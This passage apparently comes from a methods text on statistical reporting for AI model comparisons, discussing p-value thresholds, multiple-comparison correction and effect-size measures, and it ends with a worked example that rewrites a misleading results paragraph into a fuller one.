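*PaperCritic* shows how a significance threshold can mislead. Its model led Claude Opus 5 by 6.03 points (p ≈ 0.04) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5.82 (p ≈ 0.09), and only the first interval excludes zero. A reader who looks only at significance would conclude that the model beats Opus but not DeepSeek, even though Opus and DeepSeek score about 0.2 points apart. *PaperCritic* notes that its intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. With five rivals, the lead over Opus would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

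The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, which McShane and colleagues reproduce, is more moderate. It says that a p-value can indicate how poorly the data fit a specified statistical model. It also says that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and is not a good measure of evidence by itself. It recommends full reporting and says that nobody should base a decision only on whether p passes a threshold.

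Kübler and colleagues defend tests as a tool for decisions. An engineer must either release an altered model or hold it back, and a fixed threshold controls the rate of false alarms. They agree that nothing changes abruptly at the threshold. Arawjo's software puts intervals first but keeps p-values because many journals and conferences expect them.

The argument for keeping p-values is strongest for automated checks and for correcting large sets of comparisons. A report on two models can end with an exact p-value, but this adds little because the interval already contains most of the information. Which model is ahead still matters when the difference is not significant. According to McShane and colleagues, with no prior information, the probability that the leading option is truly better is 1 minus half the p-value. The paired t-test's p-value of 0.23 therefore gives B an 88% chance of being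 better on similar questions. If the two models cost the same, B is the sensible choice.

### Raw or standardised effects

Ortin requires a standardised measure of effect size, because even a very small difference becomes statistically significant with a large enough sample. Krishnamachari shares that concern but thinks readers usually understand a percentage improvement better than Cohen's d, and would use standardised measures mainly to compare results across studies.

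Recent results favour Krishnamachari. In Ortin's example, Cliff's delta is 1.0, its maximum, because every Gemini run beat every Qwen run. If Gemini's lead were half as large and the spread unchanged, delta would still be about 0.98. Verbal labels are no more reliable. Ortin calls a delta above 0.474 large, whereas Scharrenberg and Sun call anything from 0.2 to 0.5 small, so they would label a delta of 0.48 differently. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports values of Cohen's d above 30 from three runs per condition and cautions readers against interpreting them as conventional effect sizes. For accuracy scores, a report should give the raw difference first and add a standardised one only if someone will need it to combine studies.

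### A results paragraph and its correction

An analyst who relied on the 200,000 resampled scores for each model might write:

> Model B significantly outperformed model A (82.0% against 80.0%, n = 200,000 per model, Welch's t = 361, p < 0.001). The effect was large (Cohen's d = 1.14), which confirms that the improvement is important in practice.

The software did return these numbers, but readers cannot learn from them that there were 500 questions or that d divides by a standard error. If the analyst had fixed a margin of 2 points beforehand, the paragraph could read:

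> Model B answered 82.0% of the questions correctly and model A 80.0%, a difference of 2.0 percentage points (95% interval −1.3 to 5.3). Both models answered the same 500 questions once; only B was right on 40 of them, and only A on 30. The interval comes from a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples of the questions and applies to similar questions. An exact McNemar test gives p = 0.28. Cohen's d, based on the standard deviation of single marks, is 0.05. Before the evaluation, the team chose 2 points as the smallest difference that would affect its choice of model. The 90% interval (−0.8 to 4.8) includes zero and extends beyond 2 points, so the evaluation shows neither that the models differ nor that they are equivalent. The team made no other comparisons.
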